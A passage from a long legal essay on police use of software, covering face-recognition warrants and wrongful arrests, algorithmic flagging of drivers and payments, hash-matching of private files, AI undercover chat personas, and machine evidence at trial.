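On 14 February 2024 a man walked up behind another man on the street and shot him twice. City cameras recorded the shooting, but the footage was too poor for police to identify anyone. On 20 February, detectives watching a live camera near the scene saw a man similar to the shooter in build, hairstyle, clothing and walk go to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, a police intelligence unit, which ran them through Clearview AI. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025) reports that the search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert.

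Police learned that Tolbert was on parole at a flat about a block from the murder. Detective Michael Legg got a warrant to search the flat the same day, and officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit. The gunman had worn dark Adidas clothes.

The software linked the man in the shop to Tolbert, but nobody had run the gunman's face through it. The detectives decided that the man in the shop was the gunman because of his build, clothes and walk. That inference was arguably the weaker of the two, and even a perfect face match would not have made it any safer.

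Legg swore in the application that police had "received an identification" through the Fusion Center, but did not mention face recognition. The center's report carried a disclaimer that search results were only leads, that investigators had to verify them independently, and that nobody should use them in a court filing. In January 2025 the trial judge compared the center to an anonymous informant who had admitted to being unreliable, and excluded everything police had found in the flat.

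In September 2025 the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed this decision in *State v. Tolbert* (2025). A defendant who attacks a warrant in this way must show that the officer made a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. An omission can count as a false statement if the officer meant to mislead the judge or recklessly risked it. The court then removes the false material and asks whether the rest of the application would have justified the warrant. The trial judge had not ruled on whether Legg's application contained false statements or misleading omissions, so the appeal judges sent the case back without deciding whether a face match can support a search warrant.

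On 6 January 2026 the trial judge excluded the evidence again, this time with findings. According to the ACLU of Ohio, the judge found that the application contained deliberately false or reckless statements and that the rest of it did not establish probable cause. The state appealed three days later, and the ACLU and its allies filed their brief in that second appeal in April.

The prosecution has a reasonable argument that the warrant would still be valid without the match. The application also described a man who looked like the gunman and used the front entrance of 403 East 152nd Street, the building towards which the gunman had run. Police did not need his name to search there. But many men have a similar build and wear similar sportswear, and the defence says that video from the night of the murder shows the suspect entering and leaving a different building, number 363. The application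 also relied on Tolbert's parole record to identify which flat to search. A police report from the next day explained that the front entrance opened directly into that flat, but the judge who issued the warrant did not have this report.

Osorio was the wrong man, but the software may well have been right about Tolbert. American courts judge a warrant by what the officer told the judge beforehand, not by what the search turned up, so whether the software was right does not settle whether the warrant was valid. In both cases the main complaint is that a detective hid where the name came from. A judge who does not know that software produced the name cannot ask how often the software errs or whether anyone else compared the faces.

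### The known wrongful arrests

In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, which the ACLU published in April 2026, its staff members Yu and Wessler counted 14 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a false face match. Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest (2026)* reports that the ACLU has since raised its count to at least 15. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* also puts the number at "over a dozen". In most of the known cases, the person arrested was Black.

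The real number is probably higher, because people who never learn that software picked them out cannot be counted. The ACLU's brief cites a Washington Post investigation that obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations with face recognition, from police in 15 states over four years, and found that the authorities routinely did not tell defendants about its use. The count also doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police ran or how often they led to the right person.

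The fourteenth person on the list is Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. According to Yu and Wessler, police arrested her on a warrant from Maryland, a state she had never visited, and she later learned that Maryland police had relied on a false match. This is the ACLU's account, not a court's finding. If it is right, the warrant made the mistake harder to catch, because police who arrest someone on another state's warrant do not normally re-examine the evidence behind it. The officers who could see Williams's face therefore had little reason to compare it with the suspect's.

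The fifteenth is Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, whom police suspected over an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, some 300 miles away. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which sets out his claims against the police, alleges that an officer named O'Connell deliberately left out facts that pointed to Dillon's innocence when applying for an arrest warrant. According to the complaint, the application did not mention that the probe image was of low quality, or that a number-plate database indicated Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county on the days around the incident. It also left out that the suspect was supposedly a "regular" at the restaurant, which is hardly possible for someone who lives so far away. Nor did it mention that Dillon had denied everything and that his distinctive features did not match the suspect's.

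Recording Law describes these allegations as unproven. It also reports that the software rated Dillon a "93%" match. Like Keller's 0.91, that figure is not the chance that he was the man. If the allegations are true, this case is worse than Osorio's, because police not only lacked corroboration for the match but also had a conflicting result from another machine and did not tell the judge.

In Reno, Nevada, police arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's facial recognition system matched his face. Burt (2026), in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*, reports that the ACLU and the Innocence Project have taken up his case. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes Killinger's complaint, which states that the arresting officer took full responsibility under oath in January 2026. The officer reportedly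 testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there was none. This testimony is close to an admission and is stronger evidence than Killinger's word alone, although it reaches the public through his lawyers.

An arrest like this can do lasting damage even if the charges soon fail. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) investigated such an arrest in the Jacksonville area, which cost the arrested man $45,000.

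### If a dog's alert is enough, why not an algorithm's?

Defenders of these tools can point to *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a unanimous decision of the US Supreme Court. An officer stopped Clayton Harris's truck because of an expired number plate and led a drug-detection dog named Aldo around it. Aldo signalled that he smelled drugs at the driver's door handle. The officer searched the truck and found none of the drugs that Aldo was trained to detect, but found ingredients for methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, the officer stopped him again. Aldo signalled again, but this time the officer searched the truck and found nothing of interest.

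Florida's highest court had wanted records of how often Aldo was wrong on the street, but the US Supreme Court thought this too demanding. It held that if a genuine organisation has certified a dog after testing it under controlled conditions, a court may presume that the dog's alert provides probable cause, unless the defendant produces evidence against it. Aldo's two apparent failures did not change the result, because he might have smelled traces that drugs had left on the handle.

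This precedent is hard to reconcile with the view that a person must make the inference. The officer could not smell what Aldo smelled, and Aldo could not explain his alert. If a tested dog can justify a search, refusing a tested algorithm seems arbitrary, since the algorithm has probably been through far more trials than any dog.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez argued in *Plausible Cause* (2017) that probable cause is about explanation rather than statistics. In his view, police must be able to say why the facts suggest wrongdoing, and judges must be able to examine that explanation. Selbst defended the machines in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017), replying that an explanation must answer a particular question and that humans and machines have different strengths.

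Selbst's point about questions helps with face matches. Perhaps nobody can explain why the network gave Keller 0.91, but a judge mostly needs to know why police think Keller was in the yard. "He looks like the man in this picture" is a good explanation, and the judge can check it if the police attach both pictures. In this respect a face match is easier to examine than a dog's alert, although people are worse at comparing unfamiliar faces than they think. The demand for explanation therefore rules out applications that conceal a face match, but not face matches themselves.

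A better reply is that many face searches, unlike a dog, return a list of candidates whether or not the culprit is in the database. Aldo sniffed one truck, which the officer had already stopped for another reason, and he could have given no alert. If a dog had to walk past two million trucks and always sat down beside the twenty that smelled strongest, a judge would be unlikely to treat its choice as probable cause. Police could reduce this problem by setting the software to return only candidates with high scores, but they would then miss more culprits.

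The tests differ as well. Dogs and their handlers usually train and certify as a team, so the test covers the handler's mistakes too. NIST tests the algorithm, but a police match also depends on the still the officer chose and on the analyst who picked a face from the list. A police department would have to test the whole procedure on the kind of pictures it uses to get a comparable certificate. The Court in *Harris* also presumed that the defendant could challenge the dog's reliability by cross-examining the handler or calling an expert. A defendant can do neither if he doesn't know police used the software.

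Searches and arrests also differ in the harm a mistake does. *Harris* was about searching a truck, which is quick and shows at once whether the dog was right. An arrest can put someone in jail for days or months without showing whether the match was right. In theory, American law requires the same probable cause for both. Abelson (2025) argues in *The Fourth Amendment's Hidden Intrusion Doctrine* that the Supreme Court in fact considers how intrusive a measure is when it decides whether probable cause exists. If so, a match that justifies a brief search may not justify an arrest.

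The comparison with dogs therefore succeeds in part. A court that follows *Harris* has no good reason to rule that a machine can never supply probable cause, and a department that had tested its whole procedure and disclosed the match might well persuade a judge to allow a search. Arresting someone on a match alone is still unwise, because a match is usually easy to check. Someone could have asked where Osorio was when the cheque was presented, or whether Williams had ever been to Maryland. Even if the software were right nineteen times out of twenty, a few phone calls would be worth making to spare the twentieth person a night in jail. The argument is weaker in an emergency, such as when the suspect is armed and about to flee, and a sensible rule would allow for that.

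### What "sole basis" leaves open

Several American states have enacted such a rule. Washington (2020) and Colorado (2022) forbid police to use a face match as the sole basis for probable cause, and Alabama (2022) has a similar rule that also covers arrests. Maryland's 2024 law is stricter because it requires additional evidence that police obtained independently. Virginia (2022) does not let police use a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause at all, though a defendant may use one to show his innocence. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech.

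In *The Face of Criminality*, Jones (2026) favours requiring warrants for face recognition itself. A judge would then be involved before the software produced a name, which might prevent careless searches. Somebody would still have to decide what the police may do with the name.

A law against using a match as the *sole* basis leaves open how much other evidence police need. Under a literal reading, almost any additional fact is enough. Police could add that Keller is a man of about the right age who lives in the same town as the hardware shop, but the same is true of several thousand other people.

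The additional evidence may also result from the match. Police often put the matched person's photograph in a line-up and ask a witness to choose. In Detroit, after software wrongly matched Robert Williams to a shoplifter in a video, a security contractor who had seen the thief only in that video picked him from a line-up. The software had selected Williams because he looked like the man in the video, so it was not surprising that someone who had watched it chose him too. Her choice therefore added less to the match than it appeared to.

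Invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the police think their suspect is 50% likely to be guilty, and a witness picks a guilty suspect from a line-up 80% of the time. If the police found the suspect through an ordinary tip, the witness picks him 10% of the time when he is innocent, and being picked raises the probability of guilt to 89%. If software chose him for his resemblance to the culprit, the witness might pick him 50% of the time when he is innocent, and being picked raises the probability only to 62%. A "sole basis" law treats the two line-ups alike, but Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams forbids arrests based only on a face match or on a line-up that directly follows one. Maryland's demand for independent evidence could have the same effect if courts read it strictly.

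These laws also require evidence that supports the match, but they don't require anyone to consider evidence that contradicts it. If Dillon's allegations are true, one supporting fact could have satisfied a "sole basis" rule even though the number-plate records, his home address and his appearance all contradicted the match. A judge could apply the rule properly only if police disclosed both the match and the facts against it. Virginia's approach usefully requires the other evidence to be sufficient without the match, but it may also leave a judge who reads about a confident witness unaware that software chose the face the witness was shown.

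Laws that mention only probable cause, such as Washington's and Colorado's, leave another gap because they do not stop police from using a match to justify a measure with a lower standard. A constable needs only reasonable suspicion to pull over Keller's van in response to an alert, and what she sees during the stop may give her probable cause for an arrest.

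## May software investigate people whom no officer suspects?

In the face-recognition cases, police knew that someone had committed a crime and used software to find out who. Software can also search the journeys, payments or stored files of millions of people and pick out a few as possible offenders, even when nobody has reported a crime and no officer has heard of them.

Officers have always done a little of this by watching a road for anyone who seems out of place. An officer can watch only one road, but a camera network can monitor a large share of the cars in a state. It can therefore find crimes that police would otherwise miss, and also lead them to stop many more innocent people.

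### Suspicious journeys and payments

The best-documented system belongs to the US Border Patrol. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, describe it for the Associated Press, drawing on interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of records. Roadside cameras, some hidden in traffic barrels, photograph passing cars, and software reads each number plate and stores it with the location. Over time, these records form what the agency calls a vehicle's "pattern of life", and an algorithm flags vehicles with unusual origins, destinations or routes. Short trips to the border region, backcountry roads and rental cars seem to count against a driver. The reporters could not find out how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route.

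A person inspects the flag. If federal agents think it is worth pursuing, they message a local officer, who looks for a traffic offence and pulls the car over. Police call this a "whisper stop" or a "wall stop", because it walls off the real reason from the stated one.

In 2022 Border Patrol agents noticed that Alek Schott, a Houston man who sells oilfield supplies, had driven to Carrizo Springs in south Texas, stayed overnight and driven back. He had gone there for a business meeting. At the agents' request, a sheriff's deputy stopped him and accused him of drifting out of his lane. Dashcam footage later showed that he hadn't, according to Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025). Officers claimed that a drug dog had alerted to his truck and kept him at the roadside for over an hour while they searched it. They found nothing, which the deputy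 said is what happens "nine times out of 10."

Schott sued, and a Texas jury has since sided with him, as Stanley (2026) reports for the ACLU in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over*. Stanley also reports that an officer pulled over Grace Knowles during a road trip in September 2025, supposedly for staying too long in the left lane. He later told her that her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". His system had no readings of her car in New Orleans, and he had treated that gap in camera coverage as evidence that she was lying about having been there. She persuaded him that she was telling the truth by showing him a leaflet from a whiskey museum.

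Payments can attract attention in the same way. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* revealed that the Border Patrol has units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. One team picked out Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana in May. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, an analyst reviewed restricted databases, saw financial activity he associated with drug dealing, looked up Olson's criminal history and alerted the state highway patrol. A sergeant stopped Olson for an obstructed number plate. Prosecutors charged him with driving under the influence, and later with possessing marijuana with intent to sell.

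It is unclear how much of this work was done by software alone. In *Probable cause*, a series of posts on Techdirt, Cushing assumes that the government feeds bank records in bulk to an algorithm. That may be right, but the document disclosed in Olson's case, as Cushing quotes it, describes an analyst reviewing databases, and the agency will not explain its methods. The evidence on number plates is firmer because former officials described the algorithm. Even so, nobody has shown publicly whether the algorithm or an agent watching the data first singled out Schott.

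Newer products will make the line harder to draw. Flock Safety, a large supplier of plate readers, boasted in 2025 that its software could alert police to suspicious travel patterns. Stanley reports that some police already use its next-generation AI system, which can answer open-ended questions from plate readings, arrest records, case files and data bought from brokers. An officer still has to ask a question, but she presumably doesn't have to name anyone. She could get suspects by asking which cars' movements last month resembled those of drug couriers.

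### How the real reason stays hidden

American law makes it easy to conceal why police stopped a car. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a genuine traffic offence justifies a stop whatever the officer's motive. Police can nearly always find one. The deputy who stopped Schott testified that under the Texas traffic code there are "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". The state therefore seldom has to defend in court the flag that led to the stop.

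Laperruque (2026) warns in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* that AI is creating the justification for police action. That describes the officers' motive, but the legal justification for these stops is the obstructed plate or the dangling air freshener.

Police also avoid mentioning the flag. The deputy in Schott's case testified that he writes "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports, a phrase that indicates he had a tip without revealing who sent it. He had deleted a group chat with federal agents from his phone, but Schott's lawyers recovered some of the messages. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had even proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its hidden cameras. Lawyers call it parallel construction when investigators start from a secret source and then build a second trail to the same suspect that they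 can disclose.

This prevents the defence from challenging the flag and everyone else from learning how often flags are wrong. A driver who is let go with a warning has no court case in which the mistake could come out. The mistake in Schott's case came out because he sued, in Olson's because he faced charges and his lawyers were entitled to documents, and in Knowles's because the officer said more than officers usually do.

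The flag would matter legally if police had to rely on it openly, for instance to keep a driver waiting for a drug dog. Under *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), they may not prolong a traffic stop to do this without reasonable suspicion. Precedents support both answers on whether a travel pattern supplies that suspicion. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court whose territory includes Texas, repeated in 2025 that observations with innocent explanations can together amount to reasonable suspicion. In the Fifth Circuit case *United States v. Galvan-Martinez* (2026), the trial judge had counted traffic patterns in favour of a stop, along with the nearby border, the agent's experience and recent crime in the area. But in *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), the Supreme Court rejected an airport stop based mainly on a drug-courier profile, because most of the profile fitted very many innocent travellers.

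Judges may also come to question the data collection itself. They have mostly allowed police to photograph plates on public roads, and a 1976 Supreme Court ruling lets the government obtain bank records without a warrant. But in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, the Court declined to apply the bank-records rule to phone location data. A dense enough network of plate readers would record much the same information about a driver's movements.

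### Why rare crimes produce mostly false alarms

Under *Reid*, it matters how many innocent people fit a pattern, and that number can be large even if the software is very accurate. Suppose 10 million vehicles use a state's roads and traffickers use 100 of them. The software flags 99% of the traffickers' vehicles and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag 99 traffickers and about 10,000 innocent drivers, so about 1% of its flags will be right.

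The software flags many innocent drivers, even though it is rarely wrong about any one of them, because there are 100,000 times as many vehicles as traffickers. The table shows what would improve this result.

| Situation | Guilty drivers flagged | Innocent drivers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software scans all 10 million vehicles | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| An analyst then rejects 90% of the innocent and, by mistake, 10% of the guilty | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |
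| No analyst, but the software wrongly flags only 1 innocent driver in 100,000 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Software scans only 10,000 vehicles that other evidence connects with trafficking, including all 100 guilty ones | 99 | 10 | 91% |

Human review helps, but an analyst who catches nine mistakes in ten still refers eleven innocent drivers for each guilty one. Starting from other evidence helps much more, which is a practical reason, independent of privacy, for the old rule that police should suspect someone before investigating him closely.

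Courts refuse to put a percentage on reasonable suspicion, but 1% would be hard to defend. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), police had stopped 1,161 cars at drug checkpoints and made 55 drug arrests, a success rate of almost 5%. The Supreme Court still held the checkpoints unconstitutional, because police were looking for ordinary crime without suspecting any particular driver. Defenders of pattern flagging could reply that a flag does pick out a particular driver, but it is fairly weak evidence against that driver if a hundred innocent people match the pattern for each guilty one.

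The real error rates are unknown. One former agent told Tau and Burke that his programme in California found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned to recognise suspicious patterns. An official from another sector knew of no seizure based solely on plate patterns. With the numbers in the example, the software could reach 85% only if it wrongly flagged at most about 17 of the 10 million innocent drivers. The agent's figure may be accurate if he worked on roads where smuggling was common and added his own knowledge to the flags, but it would then be weak evidence of the software's accuracy.

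There is still a good argument for such systems. If one in 100,000 drivers is a trafficker and 1% of flagged drivers are, a flag raises the probability about a thousandfold. That justifies having an analyst spend five minutes on the car's record, but not searching the car. If police treated flags strictly as leads, the flags could direct them to crimes with no witness and no complaining victim. MotorBiscuit's *Police Already Use AI Looking for 'Suspicious' Drivers* describes a drug trafficker whom police in Westchester County, New York, caught in 2022 with the help of AI and more than 1.6 billion plate records. He was driving a grey Chevrolet at the speed limit, so a patrol officer would have had no reason to suspect him. The case shows that such systems can find careful criminals, though not how many innocent drivers this one also flagged.

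A former Border Patrol official compared the algorithm to the hunches that agents used to form in the field. Hunches can depend on a driver's race or accent, and nobody can rerun them to check. An algorithm that considers only routes might be fairer, and an auditor could test this if the agency recorded every flag and its outcome. The secrecy around whisper stops undermines this defence of the algorithm because it hides the results that would show whether the software is better than a hunch.

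### Scanning private files

Technology companies run a larger search, with much better results. Google scans its customers' uploaded files for sexual abuse images of children. In 2020 it sent 547,875 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes them to police, according to Judge Pan's opinion in *United States v. Johnson* (2026).

The basic method is hash matching, which Judge Newsom's opinion in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026) explains. A trained reviewer at Google looks at a picture, decides that it shows abuse and classifies it. Software then computes the picture's hash, a code that is always 32 characters long in the common MD5 format. When a customer uploads a file, Google can compute that file's hash and compare it with the stored ones. If two hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical. Google then sends the uploaded file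 to the clearing house, sometimes without any employee opening it.

An exact match barely counts as an inference, because the software recognises a copy of something that a person has already judged. This is closer to retrieving a file than to matching a face. But cropping a picture changes its hash and prevents an exact match, so companies also use programs that tolerate changes. These programs have to infer more as they tolerate more change. Google's tool for videos, which flagged Stephen Johnson's files in 2020, can match a slightly modified version of a known video or a clip of it within an otherwise innocent one.

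False alarms are a much smaller problem here than on the roads, although judges have not always used the right figures to show it. An MD5 hash can take about 340 trillion trillion trillion values, so if a company compares a trillion files with ten million stored hashes, the expected number of accidental matches is practically zero. Newsom instead quotes a guide for judges that puts the chance of two different files sharing a hash at less than one in a billion. If the chance were one in a billion for each pair, the same comparison would produce ten billion false matches. The reviewer is more likely to make a mistake. If she mislabels an innocent picture, the software will report everyone who has a copy.

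American appeal courts disagree about what police may do next. The Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, restrains the government but not private companies. Google scans voluntarily; federal law requires it only to report what it finds. If a private party has already searched something, police may repeat the search without a warrant as long as they learn nothing significant that was not already known. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a courier company had opened a damaged package and found white powder, so an agent could reopen it without a warrant. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), people had opened a misdirected parcel and read the lurid labels on film boxes but had not watched the films, so the FBI needed a warrant to watch them.

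Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that the software of a company such as Google matched but no employee opened. The dispute is over whether the match means the company has already searched the file. The Fifth Circuit in *Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth in *Miller* (2020) held that police could open the file without a warrant, and the Eleventh agreed in *Brillhart* in July 2026. The Ninth Circuit in *Wilson* (2021) and the Second in *Maher* (2024) required a warrant, as did the Fourth in Judge Thacker's March 2026 opinion in *United States v. Lowers*. Pan's court did not take a side, partly because Johnson's files may not have been exact copies.

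Newsom considers a hash very different from the label on a film box, because software computes the hash from the picture's data and it identifies the picture better than a human eye could. In his view, Google "simply used a computer to save" a second person the trouble of confirming what a first had concluded. Thacker compares an unopened file to a sealed envelope and argues that the Google reviewer's look at a stranger's file could not remove Lowers's privacy in his own. In *Maher*, the Second Circuit also held that police learned more by looking at the picture than they had from the match.

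Newsom is right that an exact match leaves almost no doubt about which picture is in the file, but he goes too far when he writes that the hash *is* the content. Nobody can reconstruct a photograph from 32 characters, and an officer who knows only the hash and a category code learns a good deal by opening the file. The courts disagree about whether those extra details matter once everyone knows that the picture is illegal.

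They also disagree about who must prove that the software works. In *Lowers*, prosecutors offered no evidence on the accuracy of Google's program and told the trial judge that a hearing was unnecessary. The judge called the program "exceedingly reliable," relying on findings from other cases. Thacker held that this was a mistake and that the government had the burden of proof. Google itself had said in an affidavit that the program also finds "very similar" pictures. This part of her reasoning seems sound even if one accepts Newsom's view of hashes, because accuracy figures for exact matching do not apply to a program that also matches similar pictures.

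The dispute affects convictions less than one might expect. A match normally gives police probable cause for a warrant, and they usually have time to get one. In *Lowers*, the report had been pending for seven months before the detective opened the files. The Second and Fourth Circuits let prosecutors use the evidence despite the missing warrant, and the court in Pan's case did the same after assuming that a warrant was necessary. But the Ninth Circuit overturned Wilson's conviction. A federal trial court in Wisconsin also refused to excuse officers on the ground of good faith, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025).

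A police officer who opens the file also acts as the human reviewer, because she can see whether the software was right before anyone searches a home. Requiring a warrant delays that check but doesn't remove it. Thacker's rule therefore protects privacy with little loss of accuracy, though it creates a lot of paperwork when companies send hundreds of thousands of reports a year.

In a separate opinion agreeing with the result in *Johnson*, Judge Randolph thought it irrelevant that no person had viewed the files before police received them. He compared the software to a drug dog: "Dogs are not human and neither are algorithms." He would have ruled that Johnson had no reasonable expectation of privacy because Google had told him it scanned for such material. Thacker had already rejected the comparison with dogs. A dog's alert may justify searching a car without a warrant because the car can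 drive away, but police must usually get a warrant to open an ordinary container, even if they suspect it holds something illegal.

The case for the scanning itself is strong. Patrol officers will never see such pictures in a private account, and the children in them are rarely able to complain, so most of these offences would probably stay hidden without automated matching. The software also exposes very little about everyone else, because an ordinary photograph produces no match and no report.

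That argument is weaker when software judges pictures that nobody has seen before. Companies also use classifiers, programs that estimate whether a new picture shows abuse. In 2022 the *New York Times* described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's system flagged the pictures, and police investigated him before clearing him. Google would not restore his account. If a classifier flagged only one innocent picture in a million, a company that checked a billion a day would still get a thousand false alarms daily.

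A court can accept hash matching without accepting classifiers. Newsom stressed that a person had viewed the same picture at the start, and he expressly left open whether a private search must involve a human. So even the appeal court that defended the software most thoroughly relied on a human judgment, which the software only had to repeat.

### Software that talks to suspects

Software can also look for offenders by talking to them. In 2013 the Dutch branch of Terre des Hommes, a children's charity, created Sweetie, a computer-animated ten-year-old girl from the Philippines. Its researchers entered chat rooms as Sweetie and waited for men to contact her. More than 20,000 people did so in ten weeks. The charity gave police the details of about 1,000 who had offered money for sexual acts on camera. Humans wrote Sweetie's messages, but the charity later commissioned a second version in which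 software would write them.

A language model makes it fairly simple to automate undercover conversations. An operator gives the model a persona, with an age, a life story and a way of writing, and connects it to a messaging account. The model reads each incoming message and the conversation so far, then writes a reply. Other software can extract names or phone numbers and alert an officer when someone proposes a crime. The officer might approve every message. If she instead reads only the conversations that produced an alert, software conducts the undercover operation and she learns of the suspect after he has incriminated himself.

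American police have bought such a product. *Wired* reported in April 2025 on Overwatch, which Massive Blue sells to police as a set of AI personas that can engage with suspected traffickers. Its examples also included a persona meant for contact with protesters. Pinal County, Arizona, had agreed to pay $360,000 for it. As of summer 2024, Overwatch had not led to any known arrests, so there is little evidence that it works. It is also unclear how closely officers supervise individual messages.

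Police in the United States may generally talk to people without a warrant and without revealing that they are police. The Supreme Court held in *Hoffa v. United States* (1966) that the Constitution does not protect someone who unknowingly confides in an informant. The main limit is the entrapment defence, which covers people whom the state induced to commit a crime they were not already disposed to commit. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents posed as several organisations and sent a man letters for more than two years before he ordered an illegal magazine. The Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he was disposed to break this law before the government first approached him.

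A chat program could do to thousands of people at once what the agents did to Jacobson. It can continue indefinitely and adapt to each target's loneliness or need for money. Suppose it contacts 100,000 people who had no criminal plans and persists until one in a thousand gives in. The police would then have 100 cases that the operation itself created. Sweetie avoided most of this danger because the researchers waited for others to make contact and propose the abuse.

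English law is stricter about whom police may approach. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords ruled that officers may offer someone an ordinary opportunity to commit a crime but should not test people's virtue at random. They need reasonable suspicion, though they can suspect a place, such as a pub where people sell drugs, rather than a particular person. A chat room where adults regularly solicit children would presumably qualify, but a social network with a hundred million users would not. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that a trial was unfair because undercover officers had instigated a drug offence instead of investigating passively.

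Rules on authorising undercover work fit software less well. The British Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 requires a senior official to find an operation necessary and proportionate before police use a covert source. But it defines such a source as "a person" who forms or maintains a relationship for a hidden purpose, and a chatbot is not a person. A court could treat the officer who runs the chatbot as the source, which would be sensible if she supervised one conversation but rather artificial if the chatbot were holding five thousand. The statute would be clearer if it required authorisation for the relationship, whether a person or software maintained it.

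Criminal offences can have a similar gap. Many laws against soliciting children assumed a real child, so a man who propositioned an animation might have committed no crime. The Dutch parliament closed the gap with a law that took effect in 2019 and covers approaches to someone posing as a child, including with a virtual creation.

Chat software has one advantage over a human informant, whose memory of a conversation may be poor or self-serving. It can record every word, so a judge can check who first mentioned sex or money and how often the suspect tried to leave. But if one man in fifty made a proposal, the transcript of his conversation alone would not show whether the program had found him by approaching fifty ordinary people or had worn him down after several refusals on other accounts. To find out, the defence would need the instructions given to the model and the conversations that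 produced no proposal.

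## Can a machine's conclusion count as evidence at trial?

Much of what police learn from software never reaches trial. The defendant pleads guilty, or detectives use a lead to find stronger evidence and leave the software out of the file. When prosecutors want to prove a fact with a machine's conclusion, they have to use evidence rules that assume facts come from people.

### Rules written for witnesses

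A witness swears to tell the truth and can go to prison for lying. The opposing lawyer cross-examines her to find out whether she had a clear view, holds a grudge or has changed her story. If Detective Osei tells the jury that a neighbour saw Keller in the yard, the judge will normally stop her because this is hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove what it asserts. The neighbour has to come to court and be questioned herself.

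If Osei says instead that the software matched Keller's face, the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, at least in American federal courts, where only a person can make a hearsay statement. Yet the jury can't test the software any better than it could test the absent neighbour. Software can't take an oath, and the engineer who trained it may live abroad and know nothing about the case.

American defendants also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them, and the Supreme Court has applied it strictly to forensic work done by people. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Court held that an expert may not tell the jury what an absent analyst had written about a drug test (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Lower courts have mostly held that a machine's own output is not a witness's statement. If a laboratory replaces an analyst with a program,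 the defendant may therefore have nobody to confront.

*AI-Based Evidence in Criminal Trials?* (Gless, Lederer and Weigend, 2024) distinguishes devices that only store data, devices that evaluate it, and devices that also change their own programming as they operate. The three law professors imagine cross-examining a BMW of the last kind, which can testify that it sounded a collision warning, but not when or why its algorithm last changed. They conclude that courts should not admit such evidence at present, because nobody can reconstruct why the device reacted as it did. This is a little too sweeping, because a manufacturer could save every version of the program and the defence could then test the one that was running, though cars seldom keep all the sensor data that the program received.

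They also warn of "function creep", the use of a device for a purpose nobody has tested it for. A carmaker may set a drowsiness alarm to sound at the first sign of fatigue, since a needless alarm does little harm and a missed one may lead to a lawsuit. In a criminal court, those early alarms work against the driver. The Swiss driver whose car had repeatedly warned him accepted a penalty order, a conviction without a trial, so no trial court examined the detector.

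In an adversarial system like the American one, each side finds its own experts, and few defendants can afford someone who understands machine learning. In Germany and much of continental Europe, judges lead the search for the facts and appoint an expert who reports to the court and both parties. Gless argues in *AI in the Courtroom* that this approach suits AI, because testing a program takes many trial runs and a full written record, which lawyers cannot produce by questioning a witness. But she finds that German law gives the defence too few ways to challenge machine evidence, and would combine the court's expert with American-style scrutiny by both sides.

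The combination makes sense because each arrangement has a different weakness. Without a court expert, a poor defendant may get no test at all. But if the court's expert is the only one, that person's mistake can mislead everyone, and judges may be slow to doubt an expert they chose. The Brazilian stadium case shows why an official expert is useful, since the state laboratory's finding was the defendant's best argument against the chatbots.

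### What DNA mixture software calculates

Courts have more experience with DNA mixture software than with most other programs that draw conclusions. The cord used to strangle a victim, for example, may carry a mixture of DNA from the victim, the killer and a shop assistant who once handled it. A laboratory examines about 15 places in the DNA, called loci, where people differ in how many times a short sequence repeats. Each person has two repeat counts at each locus, one from each parent. The laboratory plots the results as a chart of peaks, where the position of each peak shows a repeat count and its height shows roughly how much DNA had that count.

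One person's DNA gives at most two real peaks at a locus. A mixture may give four or five, and the analyst must work out which belong together. If someone left only a few cells, one of their peaks may be missing, or a stray fragment may add a peak that belongs to no contributor. Laboratories traditionally ignored peaks below a fixed height, which avoided some mistakes but discarded information.

Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix use more of that information. An analyst enters the data and an assumed number of contributors. The program tries a very large number of combinations of people and proportions, returning most often to those that explain the peaks well. From this it calculates a probability for each pair of values the unknown contributor might have at each locus. It can then compare these results with the suspect's DNA.

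The result is a *likelihood ratio*. As the article *When algorithms testify* explains, it compares how probable the DNA data would be under two propositions:

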